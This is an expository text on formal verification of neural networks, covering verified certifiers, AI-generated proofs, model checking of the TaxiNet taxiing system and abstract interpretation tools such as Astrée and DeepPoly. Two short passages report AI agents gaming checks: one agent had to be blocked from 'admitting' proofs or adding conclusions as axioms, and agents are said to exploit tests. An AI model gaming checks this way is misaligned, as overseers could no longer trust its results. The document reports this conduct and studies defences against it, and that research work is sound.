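### Verified robustness certifiers

A robustness certifier is a program that decides whether to certify that a network's answer is locally robust. One proof that the certifier is correct justifies every certificate it issues, as long as the assumptions hold. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) used Dafny to prove a certifier correct. They chose a simple kind of certifier because, by their account, verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it.

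Their certifier uses a Lipschitz bound, a number L that limits how fast the difference between two of the network's scores can change as the input moves. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a score of 5 and "speed limit" a score of 2, and L is 10. Moving the input by 0.2 can change the difference by at most 2, so "stop sign" stays ahead. Moving it by 0.3 could change the difference by 3 and erase the lead, so the certifier would not certify that distance.

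To compute L, the certifier finds how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiplies these factors. It can ignore the ReLU step, which never increases a distance. The program loops backwards from the last layer, and the proof again uses Hoare's rule, with the invariant that the current number is a valid bound for the layers covered so far. The proof applies to every network of the permitted type, so it doesn't depend on the particular values of the weights.

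The work also exposed errors in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and others. Tobler and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and rescaled two of its layers, which barely affects its true sensitivity. The earlier certifier then marked 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly labelled and robust at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any answer in which all the scores were equal. Its design was also unsound, because it approximated the stretching factors from below and so could underestimate them.

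Verification barely reduced the certifier's usefulness. On a digit network trained for robustness, the new certifier approved 95.74% of test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program, and took about 8 milliseconds per answer. Colour photographs were much harder. The network labelled only 57.7% of them correctly, and 35.95% were both correct and certified at a distance of 0.141. The best unverified result with more advanced networks was 78.1%. Most of that gap exists because the certifier can handle only a simple type of network.

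The Dafny proof takes several standard facts of linear algebra as axioms and assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit the assumption of exact arithmetic. Murray modified a digit-recognition network by adding huge constants that nearly cancel in exact arithmetic but cause large rounding errors on a real computer. The network's accuracy hardly changed, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network labels differently. On normally trained networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual distances.

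Murray then developed a certification method that allows for rounding and proved its theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies the theory is unverified and might contain bugs. The alternative is the earlier certifier, whose code is verified but assumes an idealised network.

### Proofs written by AI

Generative AI wrote Murray's Rocq proofs, while Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems. This division of labour became practical because a kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. It therefore rejects a language model's confident mistakes, although they still waste time.

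The strongest success rates come from Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. An expert can need hours or days to prove one difficult lemma. A general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them in about 380 hours of model time, with no human help. It proved 79.2% at the first attempt. After each failure, it received the error message and could try again, up to 30 times. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks. The agent also proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library where earlier systems had managed about one proof in eight.

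The researchers also had to stop the agent from cheating. Coq lets users mark an unfinished proof as "admitted" or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, so the surrounding software blocked both and checked that no lemma had been dropped or altered. The agent had no internet access, and its proofs differed from the published ones except for trivial lemmas. It also proved 72 Lean lemmas that had no earlier proof in Lean, although their Coq counterparts had been proved.

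These were favourable conditions, because experts had already stated every lemma correctly and divided the theory into manageable steps. Someone verifying new software has to do that first. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Code also writes the specifications and invariants, with human review. The workflow has produced machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan test of whether a network of points stays connected after the removal of any two. At Collins Aerospace, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues went from English requirements to verified code. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2026), they had a model write more than 40 contracts for an infant incubator's control software. In a further experiment, the model repaired the application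 code until it passed every formal check, which took under 20 minutes. The incubator was their only benchmark, and they had also used it to develop the method.

Published success rates vary widely and go out of date quickly. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), models filled in the missing proof annotations for 68% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench when the benchmark appeared, and have done substantially better since. On a larger benchmark, which requires writing verified code from a formal specification, the initial success rate in Lean was only 27%. Some benchmarks are also easy. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that two Dafny collections consist of textbook tasks averaging 19 lines of code.

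As proofs become easier to produce, the old case for reserving deduction for a few critical components weakens. Engineers could prove detailed properties of the software around a network, such as the code that checks its inputs or switches to a backup controller, and prove them again after every change. That would answer much of the 1979 complaint that programs keep changing. Proofs also become more valuable when AI writes the code. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that agents trained to pass tests can learn to exploit the tests instead of producing the intended behaviour. Requiring a proof prevents this, but an agent that writes its own specification could still choose one that is too weak, so human reviewers should focus on the specification.

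Better proof search helps less with properties that depend on a network's weights. It finds short proofs sooner, but it cannot shorten a proof that has to work through an astronomical number of cases. Engineers will still need automatic methods that handle many cases together, and they can use deduction to prove that the programs implementing those methods are sound.

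## Model checking

In model checking, a program starts from a complete description of one system, rather than from axioms as in a deductive proof, and works out whether a given property is true of it. This means checking whether M ⊨ φ, read "M satisfies φ", where φ is the property and M is a formal model. M consists of states, the possible steps between them, and the basic facts that hold in each state. It is not a "model" in the machine-learning sense, though it may describe a system that contains one.

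Model checking tests whether a particular model M satisfies a property φ, written M ⊨ φ. The result applies only to M, whereas a theorem derived from axioms holds in every system that satisfies them. But when M is finite, a program can always settle the question given enough time and memory, and nobody has to invent an invariant.

### Origins

In *Model Checking* (2009), their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall that Floyd-Hoare style proofs worked for small programs but were too hard to construct for large ones. They were also better suited to programs that compute an answer and stop than to systems that are supposed to keep running, like flight controllers. Amir Pnueli had proposed temporal logic for describing such systems. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis in France, independently found ways for a program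 to decide whether a finite system satisfies a temporal formula.

The first reactions to model checking were cool. Researchers in the logic of programs had mostly asked whether a formula is true in at least one model, and hadn't seen checking whether it is true in one given model as an interesting problem. Someone called the new method "disorienting".

Temporal logic can express both safety and liveness properties. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, as in G(|s| ≤ 1), where G stands for "always". Liveness means that something good eventually happens, as in F(s = 0), where F stands for "at some time". A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property. Refuting a liveness property requires an infinite run on which the good thing never happens. In a finite model, the model checker can present such a run as a path that leads into a loop.

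### Reachability, step by step

The basic algorithm for a safety property collects every state the system can reach:

1. Put the starting states in a set R.
2. If any state in R violates the property, stop and report the run that led to it.
3. Find every state that the system can reach in one step from a state in R.
4. If all of these are already in R, stop, because the property holds. Otherwise add the new ones and return to line 2.

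If the number of states is finite, R cannot grow forever, so the algorithm must stop.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing along a centre line. Its offset s is a whole number, positive to the right, and starts at 0. At each step the controller steers one unit back towards the line and the wind pushes the aircraft by w, which is −1, 0 or 1:

s' = s − sign(s) + w

Here sign(s) is 1 if s is positive, 0 if s is zero and −1 if s is negative. The property to check is that |s| ≤ 1 always holds. The middle column below shows the search when the controller knows the true offset. In the right-hand column, the controller relies on a neural network that may misread offset 1 as 0.

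| Round | R with correct readings | R if the network may read 1 as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 (nothing new) | −1, 0, 1, 2 (violation) |

With correct readings, R settles at {−1, 0, 1} and the property holds however long the aircraft taxis. With the faulty network, the run 0, 1, 2 is a counterexample. The wind pushes the aircraft to 1, the network outputs 0, the controller does nothing, and the wind pushes the aircraft to 2. Clarke and colleagues consider counterexamples invaluable and note that some people use model checkers only to get them. If the search continues past the violation, R settles at {−1, 0, 1, 2}, so the faulty system still satisfies the weaker property |s| ≤ 2.

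A liveness property can fail even with correct readings. The aircraft does not always return to the centre line, because a steady wind of 1 holds it at offset 1 forever. It keeps returning if we assume that calm steps never stop occurring, since one calm step brings it back to 0 from either side. A reviewer would then have to accept that assumption about the wind.

### State explosion

A system with n parts, each with m states, can have m^n states. Forty aircraft, each at one of three possible offsets, have about 1.2 × 10^19 combinations. Clarke and colleagues call this growth, known as state explosion, the major problem of model checking. In 2009, listing states one at a time was adequate for systems with about a million states. No algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case, assuming the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, but many real systems have regularities that an algorithm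 can exploit.

Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. For example, the condition "the top bit is 0" describes 128 of the values of an 8-bit number. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that binary decision diagrams, a compact way to write true-or-false formulas, would allow much larger searches. The method soon handled systems with more than 10^20 states, and later versions passed 10^120. It works less well for arithmetic, because the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the variables. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplication and addition, although multiplying by a fixed weight is easier than multiplying two variables.

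In bounded model checking, a program writes a formula for "the system starts in a permitted state, takes k permitted steps and violates the property", and a solver looks for values that make it true. For the faulty network above, the solver finds no solution at k = 1 and returns two pushes of 1 at k = 2. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs. The formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest failure, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

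A bounded search can miss failures in longer runs, such as that of the 8-bit counter, which fails only at cycle 256. One remedy is to search up to the diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two states, but this is hard to compute for a large system. Another remedy is induction. With correct readings, every state with |s| ≤ 1 leads only to states with |s| ≤ 1, which proves the property for runs of any length. When assuming the property at one step is not enough to prove it at the next, k-induction assumes it for the last k steps.

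Abstraction merges states into groups and allows a step between two groups whenever any member of the first can step to any member of the second. If an "always" property holds for the groups, it holds for the original system, but a violation found among the groups may not occur in the original system. Suppose the network reads 0 and 1 correctly but may misread 2 as 0, and the property is that s never reaches 3. We could start with two groups, "2 or less" and "3 or more". Since the aircraft can go from 2 to 3 after a misreading, the model checker reports a violation. It then tries to replay this run on the original system and fails, because the aircraft starts at 0 and cannot reach 3 in one step. The model checker therefore puts offset 2 in its own group. No step leads out of the remaining group, "1 or less", so the property holds. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement,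 and Microsoft's SLAM project used it to check software.

### Is an exhaustive search a proof?

A completed search supplies everything a proof needs, although Clarke and colleagues write that "model checking avoids proofs". In the example, the set {−1, 0, 1} contains the starting state, no step leads out of it, and none of its members violates the property. These three facts make the set an invariant in Hoare's sense, so they prove the property by deduction. The set can serve as a certificate if the model checker outputs it, but a reader who is given only the answer "true" has to trust the program.

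In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving*, a self-described manifesto, Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for model checking over theorem proving for working out what an agent knows. In the standard approach, as Fagin, Halpern and Moses describe it, an agent's knowledge is a collection of formulas, and the agent knows whatever can be derived from them. Halpern and Vardi proposed instead to represent the knowledge by a suitable model and check formulas against it. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), theorem proving for logics of knowledge had attracted little interest, partly because of the complexity of the logics.

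Artemov (2022) objects that a single model determines whether each assertion is true, so it can represent only a complete description, and many descriptions are incomplete. Halpern had conceded something similar in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, which allows for derivation when there is no fixed model.

Both sides are partly right about learned systems, because a frozen network is a fixed model of the kind Halpern and Vardi had in mind, but its surroundings are not. A modeller can allow several next steps, as the example does with the wind, but still has to list them. The search above does not cover a gust of w = 2, which would take the aircraft straight from 0 to 2. Deduction would not help here, because it would need an axiom that limits the wind.

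In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli reports a feeling that verifying large systems requires combining model checking with deductive proof. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* surveys ways to do this.

### Quantised networks as finite programs

A quantised network stores its values in a small, fixed number of bits, so its code is a finite program to which engineers can apply software model checking. *QNNVerifier* (2021) describes the first open-source tool to do this while accounting for the limited precision. The tool translates the code into a logical formula that reproduces the fixed-point or floating-point operations, then searches to increasing depths or uses k-induction. To speed up the search by orders of magnitude, it first calculates ranges for the variables and replaces smooth activation functions with discrete versions.

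The number format a network uses can change whether a property holds. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with 8-bit numbers that run from −1 to 127/128 in steps of 1/128. At x = −1, the value −x should be 1, but 1 is out of range, and on many processors it wraps round to −1. Both hidden units then output 0, so y is 0 instead of 1. The property "y ≥ 0.9 whenever x ≤ −0.9" therefore holds in exact arithmetic but fails for the 8-bit network.

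A positive result covers one pass from inputs to outputs, at the stated precision. If the engineers change the word length, they have a different program and must check it again. The result also does not cover what happens when the outputs steer a vehicle and so affect the next inputs.

### Networks in a closed loop

Much of the work on such loops concerns TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. An exact check of this loop would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could take at each position, which nobody has.

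One way round this is to check everything except the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the controller and the aircraft form a finite transition system, and the network may report anything. The analysis then yields assumptions about the network that would make the loop safe. The offset example shows what such assumptions look like. This table gives the readings that are safe at each true offset, and negative offsets mirror it:

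| True offset | Safe readings if the aircraft must stay within 1 | Safe readings if it must stay within 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any |
| 1 | positive | positive or 0 |
| 2 | already a violation | positive |

On the wider taxiway, the network can make any error at the centre without endangering the aircraft. Engineers can use such a table as a precise requirement for the network, which is hard to obtain otherwise. They still have to show that the network meets the requirement for every image. This kind of analysis does not measure how dangerous occasional violations are.

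*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats each network output as the true value plus an error, and calculates which states the system can reach over a fixed number of steps if the error stays within a bound. The equations for the vehicle and the controller are known, but the bound comes from sample data, so the safety result holds only with a stated probability.

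### Perception summarised by error rates

The other option is to accept that the network makes mistakes and calculate how often they lead to an accident. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can take a Markov chain, a model in which each step has a probability, and calculate the probability of reaching a bad state. In the offset example, suppose the three wind values are equally likely and the network misreads offset 1 as 0 in 10% of cases. The probability that the aircraft reaches offset 2 within 20 steps is then about 19%.

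Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates from 11,108 labelled images, and divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees. These are the rates for heading:

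| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Their published model is small enough to follow by hand for two steps. An aircraft that starts on the line and heads straight has a 26.6% chance of turning right at the first step, mainly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the heading limit. So about 1% of runs fail this way within two steps. PRISM did the equivalent calculation for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

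Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that rejects images when the network's internal values suggest an error. The system then takes another image, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. The guard lowers the two-step failure probability above to about 0.4%.

PRISM calculates exactly, but from estimated inputs, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also used another tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. Within two hours, FACT could handle a horizon of at most four, and only after they had removed every transition that did not occur in the data. In the one case where they could compare results with and without those transitions, removing them made little difference. But an error that never appeared in 2,101 images could still have a rate as high as about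 0.14%, at 95% confidence. They also write that the network does not confuse the left side of the line with the right, although their table lists eight images in which it does.

They state two further assumptions. The images must be independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that distribution must not change. Both fail when it gets dark. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's accuracy on heading was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 steps, if it starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

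| Light during the 40 steps | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table of error rates for all images | 30.7% |

The last row treats the light as random and independent at each step, which is unrealistic for any taxiway. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues found that failure similarly depended on the track in a simulation of a small race car. The worst-case failure probability was 6.9% over four right-hand bends and 33.8% over four left-hand ones.

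When nobody knows how the conditions will alternate, Watson and colleagues combine the search with a deductive rule. They look for an invariant, which is a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that every scenario preserves. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most ε, any sequence of k scenarios fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 1% and ten scenarios, this bound is 9.6%. The rule is sound but may overestimate the risk. It also covers only the conditions that an expert has listed and collected images for, so results for bright and dark images don't extend to snow.

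### When the probabilities come from data

A model built from measured error rates is formal in aviation's terms, but nothing ensures that it includes the real system's behaviour. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such a model may be too optimistic.

One problem is that the misreading rate is estimated from a finite sample. Suppose the 10% rate in the offset example came from 10 errors in 100 images. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%. The probability of reaching offset 2 within 20 steps, given as a single figure of 19%, could then be anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

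The other reason is that a discrete state covers a range of real situations. A network might detect 99% of obstacles at 20 metres and 81% at 30 metres. If the model puts all these distances in one state with a detection rate of 90%, that rate is too high for a car that first meets obstacles at 30 metres. More images would not correct this, because the error comes from averaging across distances.

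Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both problems. They use a statistical fit to estimate how detection varies within a state. The model checker then takes the worst value in each interval. They prove that the resulting model is conservative "with high probability", meaning that its lower limit on safety is unlikely to exceed the true value. They tested it on automatic emergency braking, including a version with the YOLO11 object detector in a driving simulator, and it was conservative where simpler models were not. The intervals have not been tested on a real road. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies that used formal methods of all kinds and found that real-world validation was limited there too.

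Intervals allow for sampling error but not for every change between testing and use. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that separate error rates for each state remain valid if a new controller merely changes how often the system visits each state. The same change would invalidate an overall accuracy figure. But if a dirty lens or a repainted taxiway changes the images at a given state, the error rates for that state are wrong, and the model checker cannot detect this.

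The probabilities need not be estimated for a language model, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses these as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, which PRISM checks against requirements such as the order in which the phases of a task must occur. State explosion is again a problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. The method therefore drops unlikely continuations and proves a limit on the resulting error. If the dropped branches have a total probability of 1%, the true chance of a violation can exceed the calculated one by at most one percentage point. Each result applies to a single prompt. The method combines the results for a sample of prompts to draw conclusions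 about prompts in general, so those conclusions again depend on data.

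## Abstract interpretation

A program that lists states one at a time cannot finish if a variable can take infinitely many values. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, instead calculates with descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 1". A description may include values that never occur, but it must include every value that does. The calculation that bounded the example network's output between 0 and 2 was a simple case of this method.

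### Domains and soundness

An abstract domain is a collection of descriptions, together with rules for calculating with them. In the interval domain, each description consists of a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Two maps connect descriptions with sets of actual values:

- The concretisation map γ takes a description to the set it stands for. It takes "0 to 3" to the set of all numbers from 0 to 3.
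- The abstraction map α takes a set to the tightest description that covers it. It takes the set {0, 1, 3} to "0 to 3".

Representing the set {0, 1, 3} as the interval [0, 3] adds 2 and many other numbers. An analysis that uses intervals therefore cannot prove that a variable whose only possible values are 0, 1 and 3 is never 2.

For each operation f in a program, the designer of the analysis supplies an abstract version f♯ that works on descriptions. It is sound if, for every description a,

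f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a))

The left side contains every result f can produce from the values a stands for, and the right side contains every value the new description stands for. For max(0, z), the interval version turns "l to u" into "max(0, l) to max(0, u)", which is sound because max(0, z) never falls as z rises.

Sound steps can be chained. If f♯ covers every result of f, and g♯ covers every result of g, then applying f♯ and then g♯ covers every result of f followed by g. The designer therefore proves soundness once for each type of operation, and the analysis is sound for every network built from those operations, whatever its weights.

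The proof needs only γ. Some sets have no tightest description, so α does not always exist. For example, there is no tightest polygon around a disc, because adding another side always allows a closer fit. Any polygon that contains the disc is still a sound description of it.

Urban and Miné note that designers usually prove soundness on paper, so the proof may contain mistakes and the code may contain bugs. The developers of the Verasco analyser used a proof assistant instead, which took much more work. Urban and Miné add that the theory can also describe other methods, including model checking and constraint solving, as abstractions, which helps engineers combine them.

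### Loops and widening

At a branch, an analyser follows both sides and then merges the results. Merging "0 to 1" with "3 to 4" gives "0 to 4", which is sound but includes values between 1 and 3 that are in neither range. A loop needs a merge after every pass, and the limits of the merged range may never stop changing.

Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop repeats x := 0.9x + 35 forever. The assignment comes from a test program in École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the web page of a tool for checking C programs. In exact arithmetic x climbs towards 350 without reaching it, so a simple calculation of the upper limit never ends. Widening forces it to end by raising any limit that is still growing to a much larger value. In the right-hand column of this table, the analyser raises it to the next value on the list 100, 1,000, 10,000:

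| Pass | Upper limit without widening | Upper limit with widening |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 100 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 94.85 | 1,000 (nothing new) |
| 4 | 120.4 | finished |

The calculation stops at the third pass because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935, which is below 1,000. The analyser has therefore found, without help, that "x is between 0 and 1,000" is an invariant in Hoare's sense. It can then lower the upper limit by recalculating from 1,000, which gives 935, then 876.5, and so on. It can stop at any point because each of these limits is sound.

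Without a list of values to try, the analyser would have raised the limit straight to infinity and falsely warned that x might grow too large for the computer to store. Networks that pass each input through their layers once have no such loops, so they do not need widening.

### Astrée on Airbus flight-control code

Astrée is the best-documented industrial use of abstract interpretation. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing it in November 2001 to prove that C programs contain no run-time errors, such as division by zero, numbers too large to store, or reading past the end of an array. The C language defines what counts as an error, so nobody has to write a specification.

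Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* why false alarms were the main obstacle. If 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, engineers would need several person-years to dismiss them by hand. The team started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They traced each alarm to the point where the analysis lost precision, then refined the analysis or added a new abstract domain.

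One of these domains, the octagon, bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Another uses ellipses to track digital filters, because intervals cannot tightly bound their outputs. The refinements cut false alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The invariant for the program's main loop took up 4.5 megabytes of text and contained about 82,000 statements. In the deductive method, a person usually has to supply the invariant, which would be impractical at this size.

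In November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes and raised no false alarms. Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's flight-control code by the end of 2004, before that aircraft first flew. IEEE CSS (2019) reports that analyzing the A380 code took 14 hours, again with no false alarms, and that Astrée has handled programs of more than a million lines.

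Two Airbus engineers give a more detailed account of the work involved. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines, with each run taking about six hours:

| Analysis | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| Widening intervals half as often | 327 |
| Also analysing each position in the interpolation tables separately | 11 |

Most of the alarms that disappeared at the last step came from a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. The function divides by the difference between entry i + 1 and entry i, which was safe because neighbouring entries always differed. But Astrée described the two positions by separate ranges, without recording that one is always the other plus one. Its analysis therefore allowed the positions to be the same and the difference to be zero. The engineers set Astrée to analyse each value of i separately.

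Some of the remaining 11 alarms were genuine. In one case the program divided by the sum of two hardware registers. It tested them just before the division, but the hardware could change their contents in between. The engineers eventually eliminated the false alarms, although they needed the developers' help with the widening.

They had to resolve every alarm, because a genuine one can hide others. After warning about a possible division by zero, Astrée assumes that the program stops if the error occurs, so it does not repeat the warning for the next division by the same variable. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas also stress that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe, since it may still steer the wrong way.

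Astrée's precision depends on specialisation. Most of the Airbus code is generated automatically from control diagrams, using a small library of components, so one improvement could remove hundreds of false alarms. Delmas and Souyris warn that a change to the program can make the analysis too imprecise again, so that the supplier must adapt the tool. A trained network has no library components whose purpose an engineer could look up, but it also has no pointers, usually no loops, and only a few types of operation.

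### Three ways to analyse the example network

Intervals failed to prove y ≤ 1 for the example network, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x from −1 to 1, because an interval for one hidden unit contains no information about the other.

Splitting the inputs at 0 solves this without a new domain. This is the earlier proof by cases, with a program doing the calculations. The Airbus engineers handled the interpolation tables the same way.

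The program does not have to guess the right place to split, because it can split a part again. If it first splits at 0.5, the right-hand part gives limits of 0.5 and 1, which is good enough, but the left-hand part gives 0 and 1.5. Splitting the left-hand part at −0.25 gives upper limits of 1 and 0.75, which completes the proof. With many inputs, however, splitting quickly becomes impractical. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once creates 2^784, or about 10^236, parts.

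A domain that keeps track of x can prove the property in one pass. On the range from −1 to 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line between its two end points, so

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels. Both bounds are loose in the middle of the range, where they allow 0.5 but the units output 0. The bound on the sum is still exact at both ends, where y reaches its maximum.

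Zonotopes achieve the same cancellation. A zonotope describes each variable as a fixed number plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Here x is simply ε. Each hidden unit gets a further symbol for the error made by replacing its bent graph with a straight strip:

- max(0, x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε₁
- max(0, −x) becomes 0.25 − 0.5ε + 0.25ε₂
- y becomes 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂

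The ε terms cancel, and the remaining symbols bound y between 0 and 1. Neither unit's description is exact. The first allows values down to −0.5, which max(0, x) cannot take, but this is harmless here.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) shows the same differences in precision with a small two-input example. The operation is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, the possible inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the property to verify is y₁ ≥ −2. For these inputs y₁ is never below −1, so the property holds.

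| Description of the four points | Lower limit on y₁ | Is y₁ ≥ −2 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Box: a separate interval for each input | −3 | no |
| Zonotope | −2 | yes |
| Polyhedron: the smallest flat-sided shape around the points | −1 | yes |

The box fails because it includes the point (0, 3), which is not one of the inputs. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) gives the zonotope as x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. The zonotope excludes (0, 3) because both equations share the symbol ε₁, which represents the tendency of x₁ and x₂ to rise together.

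*When to Trust AI* (2023) lists the domains in the same order of precision. The computing resources they require increase in that order too. An interval needs two numbers per unit. A zonotope needs a coefficient for every symbol, and the number of symbols grows with the number of units whose activity is uncertain. General polyhedra can need exponentially many inequalities. The best choice is therefore the domain that proves the property with the fewest resources, but engineers seldom know in advance which one that is.

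### From AI2 to networks with nearly a million units

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues applied these domains to realistic image classifiers with a system called AI2. They defined an abstract version of each common layer type, including convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image. They tested the system on 20 networks with up to 53,000 units. Earlier analysers, which translated a network into logical formulas, often took hours on simple networks and could not handle deep convolutional ones.

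One test checked whether a network would still recognise an image of the digit 8 if an attacker brightened any of its 84 lightest pixels by any amount, up to full white. At the usual computer precision, this allows more than 10^1154 different images. A single zonotope represents all of them exactly, and AI2 proved the property in one pass through the network.

When a ReLU unit might be active or inactive, AI2 splits the zonotope in two, processes each part and can then merge them. Merging saves time but loses information. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives a small network for which intervals and single zonotopes both fail to prove a robustness property, but an analysis that keeps two zonotopes separate succeeds.

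The next systems avoided this splitting by using approximations designed for neural networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope analyser that also accounts for rounding errors. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, it verified 97% of the test cases in an average of 133 seconds.

DeepPoly followed a year later. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, gave each variable one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and two numerical limits. If the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper bound is

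max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the bound (x + 1)/2 used above. For the lower bound, DeepPoly chooses either 0 or z, whichever gives the tighter approximation. Keeping both would be more precise, but the number of inequalities could then multiply from layer to layer. If z cannot change sign, the unit is always active or always inactive and needs no approximation. This is one reason small distances are easier to certify than large ones. In the example network, neither unit's input changes sign for x from 0.4 to 0.6, so even intervals give the exact range of y.

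DeepPoly bounds a later unit by substituting the inequalities backwards until only the network's inputs remain. Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two units in its first hidden layer can each reach 2, so intervals would limit their sum to 4. Substituting backwards cancels x₂ and bounds the sum by x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

The same technique helps compare outputs. In that network, the score for one label lies between 1 and 5.5 and the score for the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which score is higher. But the first score equals the second plus a number that is at least 1, so the first label always has the higher score.

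DeepPoly also produced the first proofs that a network recognises an image rotated by any angle within a range, using a realistic method of rotation. A single description of all the rotated images was too loose to prove this, so Singh and colleagues split the range into smaller ranges and proved the property for each.

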